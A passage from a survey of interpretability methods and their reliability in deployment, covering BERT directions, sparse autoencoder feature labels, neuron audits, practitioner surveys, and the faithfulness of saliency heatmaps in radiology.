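The sentences furthest along a direction in BERT's vector space can share a theme that the direction itself doesn't represent. Similarly, the northernmost settlements in Italy are Alpine villages and those in Egypt are Mediterranean ports, so someone who saw only one of these lists might conclude that "north" means mountains or harbours. In BERT, each collection of sentences occupies its own region, so a simple classifier could usually identify a sentence's collection from its vector. Similar sentences lie close together, so those at the edge of a region in any direction tend to resemble one another. Bolukbasi and colleagues add that annotators vary in how readily they see patterns, with one finding 1.6 per set and another 0.56.

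Some meanings held across all four collections. The researchers sorted sentences into five groups by a unit's activation and checked whether a word became steadily more common or steadily rarer from one group to the next. The same trend appeared in all four collections for 1.9% of the pairs of units and words they tested. If the order of the groups were random and the collections independent, this would happen for about one in 100 million pairs. BERT therefore has directions with a stable meaning, but 23% to 30% of pairs showed a trend within a single collection, and only a small share of those trends held in all four.

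They advise testing every interpretation on several datasets. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) applies a version of this to neurons that promote a particular next word. Its examples come from the Pile, a collection of many smaller text datasets, and every set of top examples includes text from at least two of them. The paper acknowledges that a neuron could still reach its highest activations only in one kind of text, such as ordinary prose, and that its behaviour below its maximum remains unstudied.

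### Labels on sparse autoencoder features

SAE features were supposed to be cleaner than units, and their labels often predict activations well, but a label's score also depends on which texts are used for scoring. Suppose a feature labelled "harmful requests" activates only on harmful requests, but on just 20 of every 100. Scoring often uses a mixture of texts that activate the feature and random texts. Random web text rarely contains harmful requests, so the label would predict nearly all the activations correctly and get an almost perfect score. A company that used the feature as an alarm would still miss 80 of every 100 harmful requests.

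In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured the sensitivity of features in Gemma 2 2B, an open language model. For each feature, they gave a second model 15 texts that activated it and asked for ten new texts of the same kind. A feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it. They did not give the second model a label for the feature, so a badly worded label could not lower the score.

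Of 1,347 features with label scores of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) responded to half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 (2%) responded to a fifth or fewer. These failures seem to be real, because when people compared 62 of the texts that had failed to activate a feature with the original examples, they judged 79% of them indistinguishable, against 83% for texts that did activate it. One known cause is that a feature for mathematics may not activate on algebra because the SAE has a separate algebra feature. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 features, but 0.85 to 0.87 in SAEs with a million, which have more of these narrow features.

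These averages probably make the SAEs look better than they are. Tian and colleagues could test only features that were active often enough to supply 15 examples and still responded when the surrounding text was shortened. This excluded about 79% of the features in the largest SAEs. A monitoring team might care most about rare features, or about ones that depend on a long conversation. The new texts also imitate examples from the reference dataset, so the test finds gaps close to that dataset but provides little evidence about entirely different kinds of traffic.

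A label can also fit many features at once, as McCann found with "plural nouns". According to the experts' notes, one of those features was active in algebra, others in scientific text or code, and others in several languages. On average, someone who knew only a feature's label would still have had about seven features to choose from. McCann proves that two features with the same label and the same activations on the scoring texts must get the same score. If the scoring texts contain no algebra, a feature for plurals in algebra and one for plurals everywhere else become easy to tell apart only after users start asking about algebra.

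The dataset affects an explanation even before anyone labels a feature, because the SAE is trained on text. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) warns that an SAE trained on text unlike the model's own training data can learn "Fake Features", which reflect that text more than the model. Still, SAEs often reconstruct activations well on text that differs from their training data. *Llama Scope* (2024) trained SAEs on passages of 1,024 tokens and ran them on documents of 8,192. Over the last 1,024 tokens, the reconstruction error was 12% higher than on the training data, and the number of active features rose from 50 to 55. This decline is modest, but feature labels can become less accurate even when the SAE still reconstructs activations accurately.

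*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) provides a more direct test. It searched Gemma 2 for features that indicate whether a question is answerable and tried them on several datasets. Some features worked on all of the datasets, but the standard search failed to find them. For an operator, this is almost as bad as having no such features, because choosing the right one would require labelled examples from the new kind of text.

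Some of the instability comes from the random starting weights rather than the data. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same model and text with different starting weights. In one SAE with 131,000 features, only 30% were shared between runs. A researcher who gets different features after changing the training text therefore cannot attribute the difference to the text without also measuring how much features vary between runs on the same text.

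### Neurons with one main job

Work from late 2026 suggests that the neurons of language models are much easier to label than these results imply. Cammarata reports audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, in which roughly 90% of neuron poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the change to better tools and newer models. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides separate support, finding that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with SAE features. This removes one of the main reasons for training an SAE.

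A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activation. A neuron with one function when its activation is positive and an unrelated one when it is negative therefore counts as two clean poles. A gallery of the highest activations shows only the positive pole. In Shone and Dunlap's example, a neuron adds "John" through its negative activations, so such a gallery would not show that function.

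These findings conflict less directly with those of Bolukbasi and colleagues than they seem to, because "neuron" means different things in the two cases. In the BERT study, it is one coordinate of the vector that a layer passes on. In the 2026 work, it is a hidden unit inside a feed-forward block, where a non-linear function acts on each unit separately. That function makes it useful for each unit to have one meaning. A coordinate is much less likely to have a meaning of its own, and in BERT the coordinates did no better than random directions.

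If most neurons respond mainly to one concept, two reference datasets that both include that concept should produce the same label. A dataset without it can produce a misleading label, because a gallery always has ten top examples, even when none of them activates the neuron strongly. Cammarata describes a neuron for the Titanic that responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. In a dataset that never mentions the Titanic, the neuron's top examples would probably be about ships and engines, and so would its label.

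A small sample of text could also easily miss a neuron's rare second function. The companion paper by Tigges and colleagues describes a Colorado neuron with a rare "Tornado" mode. The 90% estimate also depends on how many weak activations the auditor counts and how broadly "one thing" is defined. testingthewaters draws attention to the prompts behind such findings, which are also a reference dataset. Even so, a unit with one main function and a few related ones is a much smaller problem than one whose meaning changes completely with the text, and the 2026 evidence suggests the second is uncommon for neurons of this kind.

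### The argument against production use

The first argument against relying on these explanations in production is that they can leave out concepts. Network Dissection chooses labels from its dataset, and TCAV tests the concepts that an analyst supplies, so a concept missing from the reference dataset cannot appear in the explanation. TCAV therefore missed the planted signals in Adebayo and colleagues' X-ray models when they tested only anatomical concepts. Similarly, a gallery can show only inputs from its dataset. Written labels are a partial exception, since a language model given horses and zebras may write "horse-like animals", which also covers donkeys.

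Deployment data move away from the reference dataset, sometimes in ways that nobody would think to label. To imitate the differences between medical devices, Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, trained a classifier on microscope images in which cancerous tissue had extra contrast, then changed the contrast of test images by 3%, which is almost impossible to see. Even when they supplied contrast as a concept, TCAV's values for individual images had a rank correlation of only −0.09 with the measured change in the classifier's predictions. Their own method, which moves the activations a whole step in the direction of the concept and runs the rest of the network again, had a correlation of 0.85. An analyst can therefore supply the right concept and still get a wrong answer from TCAV's gradient.

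TCAV's significance test may not be much protection either. Pfau and colleagues tried it on pairs that ought to be unrelated, colours for the class "apron" and textures for "great white shark", and every concept came out significant. They chose these pairs by intuition, and a network could well use colour to recognise aprons, but a test that rejects none of these concepts is hard to trust. Their replacement compares the concept's score with the scores obtained after shuffling the labels of the example images. With this test, none of the concepts was significant after a correction for multiple tests.

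An operator could keep adding new concepts, but someone has to label examples of each one. Pfau and colleagues used 100 to 300 examples per concept. At 100 each, Broden's roughly 1,200 concepts would need about 120,000 examples, although one photograph can serve for several concepts. Network Dissection also needs outlines of where each concept appears. For SAE features, a language model can write the labels, but people still have to check them. According to *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), researchers typically inspect around a hundred features by hand, while an SAE usually has between 16,384 and 262,144. They therefore inspect at most 0.6% of the features.

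An operator therefore can't assume that an explanation from a curated dataset still holds, and checking it properly would take ongoing work. This argument seems right, but it doesn't establish how often the explanations fail. In Ramaswamy and colleagues' experiment, half the labels changed between two datasets of everyday photographs. Most of the SAE features that Tian and colleagues could test were reliable on similar text. The argument also doesn't apply to gradient maps or Grad-CAM, which use no reference dataset.

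Operators can notice some of the drift without labelling anything. If 1 in 100 of the house interiors contained a pool table, the share of photographs that activate the imaginary unit at the start of this section would rise from 1% to 4%. That increase would not reveal the horses, but it would give operators a reason to look. A rise in an SAE's reconstruction error, like the 12% on long documents, could be a similar warning.

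### Real traffic, new labels and synthetic inputs

The most direct remedy is to use the inputs that users send as the reference dataset. Researchers seldom do this. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) includes a table of the text that each of 16 studies based its labels on. Most used web text or research datasets, and only one is listed as using conversations between people and chatbots.

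Finding rare inputs requires a large sample. If one request in 100,000 is of a certain kind, a random sample of 10,000 requests has about a 10% chance of containing at least one. For a 95% chance, the operator needs about 300,000 requests, each containing something a user wrote or a patient's scan.

The privacy problem is worse for galleries than for most statistics because galleries show individual inputs word for word and favour unusual ones. In the Quora collection, Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the 1% of sentences furthest from the rest filled 48% of the places among the top examples. An unusual message is also more likely to identify the person who wrote it. A company could have a language model write the labels and then delete the examples, but then nobody could check the labels. It could also restrict the sample to users who agree to take part, but their requests may differ from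 everyone else's.

Refreshing the dataset at intervals takes only computation for galleries and for labels that a language model writes. Software can also supply examples of some visual concepts. Pfau and colleagues got their examples of "red" by taking the 100 images with the strongest red channel, and software can alter contrast or blur. For a concept such as "surgical drain", a person who can recognise one would still have to find the examples. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest choosing a reference dataset that resembles the model's training data, which should help to describe what the model has learned. In production, the dataset would also have to resemble the data the model now receives.

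Retraining the SAE on fresh text is riskier than relabelling its features. Two runs on identical text can have only 30% of their features in common, so if an alarm or written record refers to feature 5,012, that feature may have no counterpart in the new SAE. Kim, Lee and colleagues compare labels from three language models and treat agreement as a sign of reliability, but this does not help with missing data, because three models given only house interiors will all produce the label "pool table". They also draw examples from the whole range of a feature's activation instead of only the top, which would have revealed the pool tables in a dataset that had both.

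Synthetic inputs seem to avoid the dataset altogether. For images, this method is called feature visualization. A picture optimised to activate the imaginary unit could show a horse even if nobody had a photograph of one. But it would probably show only the horse, because the optimisation maximises activation and the pool table reaches just 8. Generating several different pictures, as *Feature Visualization* does, might reveal both the horse and the pool table. In Casper and colleagues' benchmark, though, no method of this kind helped people identify a planted trigger more than half the time.

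Text is harder because a word can't change by a small amount in the direction of a gradient. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) describes studies that instead feed a model short artificial sequences of words and look for a theme in the ones that activate it most. Someone still has to choose the words, so the explanation still depends partly on the choice of data. *FaithfulSAE* avoids outside data by having the language model write its own training text. That text reflects what the model tends to write, which may differ from what its users write. Synthetic examples cause a similar problem for detectors that later have to work on real traffic.

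Each neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. This vector is part of the model's weights, so it can be read without any inputs. Shone and Dunlap combine a reading of this vector with top examples and automated descriptions to choose neurons that detect harmful text. Without labelled examples, these neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than trained classifiers. The vector alone can show that a neuron promotes "John", regardless of the dataset, but finding out which users' requests will activate the neuron requires running requests through the model.

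## Surveys of research and practice

Researchers ran nearly all the tests described so far on models they could freely examine. Evidence about how companies use explanations comes mostly from interviews and questionnaires. The samples are small and the answers are self-reported, but studies from 2020 onwards have repeatedly found that explanations go mainly to the people who build models, and that those people often have no good way to check the explanations.

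### Explanations for engineers

Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about 50 people at about 30 organisations for *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020). Around 20 were data scientists whose teams did not yet use explanations. The other 30 or so described how their organisations had deployed them. Most of these organisations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops good practice for AI, and about half were companies.

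Most of the explanations went to machine-learning engineers, who used them to debug a model or check it before release. Of the eight deployments the paper lists, five served engineers, and the other three served loan officers, risk analysts and content moderators. None served the person whose loan, insurance premium or post was at stake. Attribution was by far the most popular technique, usually as Shapley values for the columns of a table. No interviewee reported deploying a method that describes a whole model, as TCAV does, though some had researched such methods.

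Engineers at a company that detected facial expressions in videos of drivers used gradient heatmaps to check that a smile detector relied on the mouth. On small datasets, the heatmaps also helped them work out why it detected smiles that weren't there. Their detector for raised cheeks relied on the mouth too, because people usually raise their cheeks when they smile. The heatmaps were successful here, though the engineers already knew which part of the face the model should use.

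The approach did not scale. The company had 100 million frames, and a person viewing one heatmap per second for 2,000 hours a year would need about 14 years to see them all. Averaging the heatmaps doesn't help, because the same pixel may show a mouth in one frame and a window in the next. (Averages make more sense for a loan table, where the same column holds every applicant's income.) The company considered using software to group similar heatmaps, but a person would still have had to label each group.

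Bhatt and colleagues asked why so few explanations reached the people affected. Speed was one obstacle. An insurer wanted to show drivers which past customers had most influenced their premiums, but the calculation took too long and often picked out the same few unusual drivers for everyone. Three organisations were concerned about privacy, because an explanation can leak information about the model or its training data. Some interviewees worried that explanations reflected correlations with no causal basis. Many organisations had never decided what they wanted explanations for. One scientist said that senior managers had promoted explainability and that it sometimes became a formality.

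The obstacle that matters most for faithfulness is that organisations treated domain experts' judgement as the right answer, so explanations that disagreed with it looked wrong. For example, a company that explained credit models found that LIME's explanations contradicted human intuition. The company may have been right to be suspicious, since other researchers have traced instability in LIME to its random sampling. But a faithful explanation will also contradict intuition when the model relies on something it shouldn't, and engineers most need to see explanations of this kind.

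Some of the data scientists who were not yet using explanations wanted them for monitoring. One organisation could already measure how far each input feature had drifted since release, and wanted to know which of the drifting features mattered to the model. Limiting alarms to those features would prevent many false alarms, but the alarms would then depend on the attribution scores, so a feature wrongly scored near zero could drift without anyone investigating.

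### Visual tools tested on familiar data

In *Are We Closing the Loop Yet?*, Subramonyam and Hullman (2023) examined research on interactive visual tools meant to help experts improve a model. They started with 414 papers from 2010 to 2022, found 76 that met their criteria, and analysed 52 of those, spending two to three hours on each.

In half of the 52 papers, machine-learning experts helped decide what the tool should do. Only five papers involved both machine-learning experts and experts in the field where the model would be used, although many of the tools required both kinds of knowledge. In three papers, the authors were the experts. In several, the experts who had helped design the tool also helped evaluate it.

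The papers used well-known datasets, including ImageNet in nine papers, CIFAR-10 in seven and MNIST in six. Every paper included a case study in which someone gains an insight from the tool, and about two thirds also reported users' opinions. Only eight measured how well people performed with the tool. Just 19 described what happened to a model after someone acted on an insight, so more than 60% gave no concrete evidence that the tool had improved anything.

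In many case studies, people notice something that was already known. One display showed that a digit classifier confuses 1, 2 and 7, which have similar shapes. Another showed that a classifier tells black bears from brown bears by colour. Such results establish that a tool can display a true pattern, but not that the patterns it displays are usually true.

Suppose a tool shows 20 apparent clusters in a network's activations on MNIST, and three of them match known confusions between digits. The researchers publish a case study of those three and dismiss the other 17 as accidents of the layout, so readers can't tell from the case study how many clusters were false. A hospital then runs the tool on its own scans and also sees 20 clusters, but its staff have no list of known patterns, so they can't tell which to dismiss. If only three are real again, 85% of the leads are false.

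Tuning adds to the problem. Sixteen of the papers used t-SNE, which plots data with many dimensions as points on a flat page and, with the wrong settings, can show structure that isn't in the data. Researchers can adjust the settings until the expected clusters appear in a familiar dataset, but with new data they don't know what to expect, so they don't know when to stop. Subramonyam and Hullman call this overfitting, by analogy with a model that has learned its training set too closely. In their X-ray experiments, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues found a similar gap between confirming a suspected flaw and discovering an unsuspected one.

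Rediscovering a known problem is still a sensible first test, because a tool that can't show a well-known confusion between digits is hardly worth trying on scans. Subramonyam and Hullman accept such exploratory work and object only when papers draw general conclusions from it. To support those conclusions, researchers would have to compare people with and without the tool over many cases.

Their own percentages are approximate. They both read five papers at the start, but only one of them coded each of the others, and they don't explain how they chose 52 papers out of 76. A few coding errors would not change the main finding, though, because only eight of the 52 papers measured users' performance.

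### What 617 papers claimed to test

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues argue in *Position* (2026) that researchers should agree on definitions and tests before producing many more methods. To survey current research, they used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 papers on explanation from three leading machine-learning conferences.

According to these answers, 77% of the papers mainly proposed a new method, and 11% gave a formal definition of what an explanation should achieve. Faithfulness tests were claimed by 56%, but only 11% claimed to have run a user study. In smaller samples from two 2025 conferences, user studies were more common, at about 19% for the vision conference and 20% for the language conference.

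Moshkovitz and colleagues checked 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 22. The sample is small, but mistakes at this rate would hardly affect the faithfulness figure. If 12% of the answers were wrong in each direction, the true share would be 58% instead of 56%. A bigger problem is that the figure counts claims, regardless of the quality of the evidence. A paper that reports only an insertion score would count, although Zhang and McMillan showed that maps resembling noise can get the best insertion scores. The share of papers with good evidence of faithfulness must be lower, though nobody has measured by how much.

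Researchers who publish at machine-learning conferences often test an explanation against the network but seldom try it on people. Those who build visual tools regularly show explanations to people, but they seldom measure whether the explanations help those people do anything better.

### What 34 users said

Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 43 people about a recent project. They excluded nine who had used only models simple enough to understand directly, leaving 34 who had explained a more complex model. Of these, 24 worked in academia and six in industry, so the respondents were mainly researchers, though the paper often calls them practitioners.

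| Answer | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| Used attribution methods | 70.6% | 24 |
| Explained the model to machine-learning researchers or practitioners | 61.8% | 21 |
| Explained the model to experts in another field | 50.0% | 17 |
| Explained the model to non-experts | 29.4% | 10 |
| Compared explanations with expert knowledge | 44.1% | 15 |
| Used a quantitative measure of correctness | 35.3% | 12 |
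| Did not check faithfulness, or assumed it | 23.5% | 8 |
| Did not know how to check quality | 44.1% | 15 |
| Said explanations helped significantly | 44.1% | 15 |
| Said explanations helped moderately | 32.4% | 11 |

Respondents could name several purposes. Twenty wanted to understand patterns in data, 20 to increase trust, and 18 to debug or improve a model. Only three mentioned complying with regulations. Respondents chose methods mainly because they were easy to use or popular, and 10 of the 34 cited rigorous research as a reason.

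People probably check faithfulness even more rarely than the 23.5% figure suggests. The most common check was a comparison with expert knowledge, as Bhatt and colleagues had also found in companies. By Jacovi and Goldberg's argument, that comparison measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

Even so, about three quarters of the respondents said that explanations had helped them at least moderately. The weight of that finding depends on what they used the explanations for. In debugging, developers can test what an explanation suggests. If a heatmap highlights a watermark, and the developer removes the watermark from the training images and the model then does better on new ones, the developer has good evidence of a flaw whether or not the heatmap was faithful. But a convincing, unfaithful explanation can increase trust as well as a faithful one can, so someone who used explanations to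 increase trust and succeeded may have learned nothing about the model. The published totals don't separate the benefit by purpose.

The totals also don't show whether the people who skipped the checks were among those who benefited. Of the 34 respondents, eight skipped the checks and 26 reported at least moderate benefit, so the two groups might not overlap at all. At least seven of the 15 who did not know how to check quality must have reported at least moderate benefit, because only eight respondents reported less. These seven or more people may well have been right that the explanations helped, but their reports are weak evidence that the explanations were faithful.

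Moshkovitz and colleagues go further and write that practitioners ignore quantitative measures because nobody has proved them relevant to real work. This may be true of some practitioners, but the survey did not ask for reasons, and not knowing how to check would explain the result equally well.

With only 34 respondents, the survey's estimates are imprecise. If the sample had been random, 15 out of 34 would be consistent with a true share of about 29% to 61%, and eight out of 34 with 12% to 40%. These ranges don't account for bias from respondents choosing to take part. Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that people who found explanations useful may have been keener to answer, which would inflate the reported benefit. The survey could easily overstate checking too, since academics who volunteer for a survey about explanation methods probably check more carefully than a typical product team.

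This sample shows that some people with direct experience of these methods use them without checking them, and some say they don't know how to check. Only six of the respondents work in industry, so the sample can't establish how often this happens in companies.

### Companies in 2025 and 2026

*Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (Dhaini, Müller and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to covering production use. The researchers contacted 94 specialists in explainable language processing and interviewed 15, ten of whom are listed in the paper's table as working in industry. All ten used SHAP or LIME, and six of the 15 used gradient methods such as Integrated Gradients. For text, these methods score or highlight words. One interviewee had found them helpful for seeing why a model accepted or rejected an insurance claim.

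Even so, 11 of the 15 said their methods were not sufficient for their goals. Moshkovitz and colleagues found a more favorable result, but they asked a different question, and a method can help moderately and still fall short of what a project needs. The obstacles had changed little since 2020. Interviewees still struggled with slow explanations and with judging their quality, and some complained of unmaintained software libraries. SHAP and LIME run the model on many altered copies of each input, so they need more computation for larger models, and interviewees considered the usual methods infeasible for large language models.

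*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of earlier studies, reports that companies have used explanation toolkits more in recent years, and that practitioners increasingly customise SHAP and LIME to highlight the features most relevant to their audience. This should make explanations easier to read, but it could also hide a flaw in the model. For example, if a model relies on a hospital tag in a scan, an explanation customised for radiologists might leave the tag out because they wouldn't think it relevant.

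A company may also be unable to look inside the model. The Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority surveyed financial firms in 2026, and about 100 completed every question. *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems these firms considered most important. Only 24% of the firms said they understood such systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances. These figures cover AI systems in general, not explanations, but dependence on suppliers can limit which explanations a firm can produce. Gradient maps and SAE features require access to the model's internals, which a supplier may not give. The customer can still use occlusion or SHAP, which need only the model's outputs.

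Some financial firms are putting less weight on understanding the model. Interviewees in finance told Bhatt and colleagues (2020) that they saw explanations as a tool for the internal audits that regulators require. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that several participants said the traditional emphasis on how a model turns inputs into outputs was untenable for increasingly complex AI. They wanted more emphasis on testing and monitoring outcomes and on setting limits. This approach avoids the question of faithfulness, but it works best where outcomes soon become known. A lender may wait years to learn which loans will default, and may never learn whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

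People outside the development team may not want visual explanations. *Healthy skepticism in AI* (Marai, Baaden and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical prediction system that came with a gallery of similar patients. People who had helped build the system loved the gallery, but wider audiences neither used it nor saw its value. Marai and colleagues compare this to their own lack of interest in how spam filters work. Their evidence comes from a handful of their own projects, so it can't show how common this indifference is. They also argue that visual explanations were designed to persuade sceptical users, whereas many people now trust AI too readily. A picture that raises trust could make those users' overtrust worse.

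## Heatmaps in medical imaging

In radiology, people outside the development team already use software that shows heatmaps. Many large vendors of chest X-ray software mark suspected findings on the image, so a radiologist may see a warm-coloured patch over a possible nodule. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (Durak, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues, 2026), a review for practising radiologists, calls the heatmap the most widely used kind of explanation in the field. An expert can also outline the disease on a scan, and researchers can then compare the outline with the heatmap. This check is harder to make on the inputs of a loan model.

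### Heatmaps against radiologists' outlines

In work published in 2022, a team at Stanford University compared heatmaps with radiologists' outlines on 668 chest X-rays. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding to provide the reference answers. Three others outlined the same findings independently, to show how closely one expert matches another. The team then computed heatmaps with seven methods, including Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and occlusion, and turned each into an outline by keeping only its brighter part.

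Grad-CAM generally performed best of the seven heatmap methods. Averaged over the ten findings, its overlap with the correct outlines (the shared area divided by the combined area) was still 24% lower than that of the three radiologists. On an easier test, which required only that the brightest pixel lie inside the outline, it did 29% worse than they did. Grad-CAM's overlap was significantly lower than the radiologists' for five findings and significantly higher for two: partial collapse of the lung and consolidation (fluid or other material filling the air spaces). Radiologists often disagree about where such findings end. Even for an enlarged heart, which the three radiologists outlined most accurately, their overlap with the correct outlines was only 0.72.

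The maps did worst on findings that were small or had complicated shapes. For lung lesions, Grad-CAM's overlap was 76% below the radiologists'. For support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, its overlap was 0.163, and the brightest pixel lay on the device only 36% of the time, compared with over 90% for the radiologists. Yet the classifier detected devices very well, with an AUC of 0.97, meaning it had a 97% chance of scoring a random scan with a device above a random scan without one.

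Part of the problem is resolution. On an X-ray about 2,000 pixels wide, each cell of Grad-CAM's coarse grid covers roughly 143 × 143 pixels. If a lesion measures 60 × 60 pixels and the map highlights only the cell that contains it, the overlap is 3,600 divided by 20,449, or 0.18. That is a low score, even though a map could hardly do better on that grid.

A low score may also result from a flaw in the classifier. Classifiers for pneumothorax, in which air escapes around the lung, have learned to recognise the chest drains that doctors use to treat it. A faithful heatmap for such a classifier would highlight the drain, so it would barely overlap with the radiologist's outline of the pneumothorax. An unfaithful heatmap could score just as low, whether or not the classifier was sound. The Stanford team acknowledges that its results can't distinguish these cases.

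A high localisation score is also ambiguous. An enlarged heart appears in much the same place on every frontal X-ray, so a map that always coloured the middle of the chest, regardless of the network, would overlap with it fairly well. Localisation therefore measures whether the map agrees with a radiologist, which Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility. It is evidence about faithfulness only when something else, such as a planted hospital tag, establishes what the classifier relies on.

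Localisation scores also vary a lot between tasks. Durak and colleagues cite a mammography study in which the map's peak fell inside the lesion in 41% of cases for Grad-CAM and 30% for Grad-CAM++. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports a peak inside the lesion in 91% of cases and an average overlap of 0.72. A hospital therefore can't assume that one product's localisation score applies to another.

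Some evidence links a heatmap's position to whether the diagnosis is right. *The Association Between Heatmap Position and the Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence* compared four algorithms for diagnosing polyps in the bowel, and all four were more accurate when more of the heatmap lay on the polyp. In the Stanford data, overlap was somewhat higher when the classifier was more confident (a rank correlation of 0.285). A large, clear polyp may be both easier to diagnose and easier for a heatmap to cover, so the association doesn't establish that the maps were faithful. It could still be useful to a doctor who only wants a warning of likely errors.

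*Hierarchical diagnosis of breast phyllodes tumors enabled by deep learning* describes a study in which radiologists learned that the model might be unreliable when its heatmap extended beyond the edge of the tumour or was mostly blue. This guidance works only if errors usually produce such maps. But in Ahmed and Syfullah's sign-language classifier, the heatmaps for all five errors they examined were focused on the hand.

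### Small changes that separate the map from the prediction

Zhang, Chao and colleagues, in *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, avoided the need for outlines. They reasoned that a trustworthy map should change when the prediction changes substantially, which they call sensitivity, and stay put when the prediction stays put, which they call robustness. To measure both, they alter each image $i$ slightly and record how far the prediction moves from $p_i$ to $p_i'$ and how far the map moves from $m_i$ to $m_i'$. Their prediction–saliency correlation is the ordinary correlation between the two distances over all the images:

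$$\text{PSC} = \text{corr}\big(D_{JS}(p_i, p_i'),\; D_{JS}(m_i, m_i')\big)$$

where $D_{JS}$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. A value of 1 would mean that maps move in step with predictions, and 0 that the two movements are unrelated. Zhang and colleagues count anything above 0.5 as high.

They used 191,229 frontal chest X-rays, though nearly all of these served to train and tune two standard classifiers, and the test set had 202. For the sensitivity test, a search procedure adjusted the pixels of each test image, by amounts too small to notice, until the prediction flipped while the map stayed as it was. For the robustness test, the procedure kept the prediction fixed and pulled the map towards a square in the top right corner. These are some of the results for one of the classifiers, DenseNet-121:

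| | Gradient | Grad-CAM | Integrated Gradients | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction flipped: similarity of new map to original | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Prediction flipped: PSC | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| Prediction kept: similarity of new map to original | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Prediction kept: similarity of new map to the corner square | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
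| Prediction kept: PSC | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.12 |

In the first test, the classifiers' AUC fell from 0.88 to between 0.01 and 0.05, so they ranked nearly every healthy scan above nearly every diseased one. In one example, the predicted probability of a partly collapsed lung dropped from 67% to 2% while the maps looked much the same. In the second test, the AUC remained 0.88 and the highlighted areas of the maps moved to the corner. Across both classifiers and all seven methods, the PSC never exceeded 0.26 in the first test or 0.13 in the second. Zhang and colleagues reached similar conclusions with a brain tumour classifier, using 7,022 MRI images.

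The similarity scores in the table use SSIM, which Cardozo and colleagues found can be high even for pure noise. But in the second test, maps that had visibly moved scored 0.32 to 0.54 against the originals, so scores of 0.76 and above do indicate maps that had hardly changed.

The PSC values are harder to interpret. In the robustness test, the search keeps the predictions almost constant, so there is little variation to correlate and a value near zero is nearly inevitable. In the sensitivity test, the Jensen–Shannon divergence compares distributions, so it presumably ignores how strong a map is overall. For example, a map might score four regions of a lung 8, 4, 4 and 0, then 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0 after the image is altered. The map faithfully shows that the evidence for disease has almost vanished, but its distribution is unchanged. A viewer would also miss the change if the software rescales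 its colours for every image.

The experiment shows that a doctor can't infer the prediction from the map, because the same map can accompany opposite predictions. Maps can also differ considerably when the prediction stays the same. This doesn't prove that each of these maps was unfaithful, since a classifier may use the same patch of lung to reach opposite predictions. How often such mismatches between map and prediction occur on ordinary scans is unknown. The experiment used the worst image changes its search could find, while a new scanner or a patient who moves alters an image in other ways. Zhang and colleagues plan to simulate such natural variation.

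They also tested a commercial vendor's research prototype, whose network they could not inspect. They altered images using three classifiers of their own and gave the altered images to the prototype, which drew its own heatmaps. Its average AUC on four findings fell by 8.6%, while its heatmaps stayed very similar to the originals (above 0.88). This is weaker evidence than the results from the local classifiers, because AUC could fall modestly even if many predictions barely changed, and for those predictions an unchanged heatmap is correct. In the four cases they print, however, the predicted probabilities changed a great deal.

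Two radiologists, both among the paper's authors, then tried to pick the altered image from each of 270 pairs, after practising on 150 labelled pairs. The radiologist with 15 years of experience in chest imaging was right for 121 pairs, and the one with two years was right for 63. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the changes are hard to see and that experience may help.

However, guessing would give about 135 correct answers. The more experienced radiologist's 121 is consistent with guessing, so there is little sign that experience helped. The other radiologist's 63 is far too low for chance. Either that reader could see a difference and consistently mistook the altered image for the original, or undecided pairs were counted as wrong. The changes were too subtle for either radiologist to label the images reliably, but they may still have been visible.

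*Gradient-Based Saliency Maps Are Not Trustworthy Visual Explanations* (Venkatesh, Mutasa and colleagues, 2024) tested six saliency methods on X-rays of limbs and joints. None met all four of the paper's criteria for trustworthiness, although five passed the test for sensitivity. The paper recommends rigorous evaluation before any clinical use.

### What heatmaps do to clinicians' decisions

Doctors see a heatmap together with the software's answer, so a study that compares doctors with and without the software measures the combined effect of both. To separate the two effects, researchers also need to have doctors read images with the answer but no heatmap.

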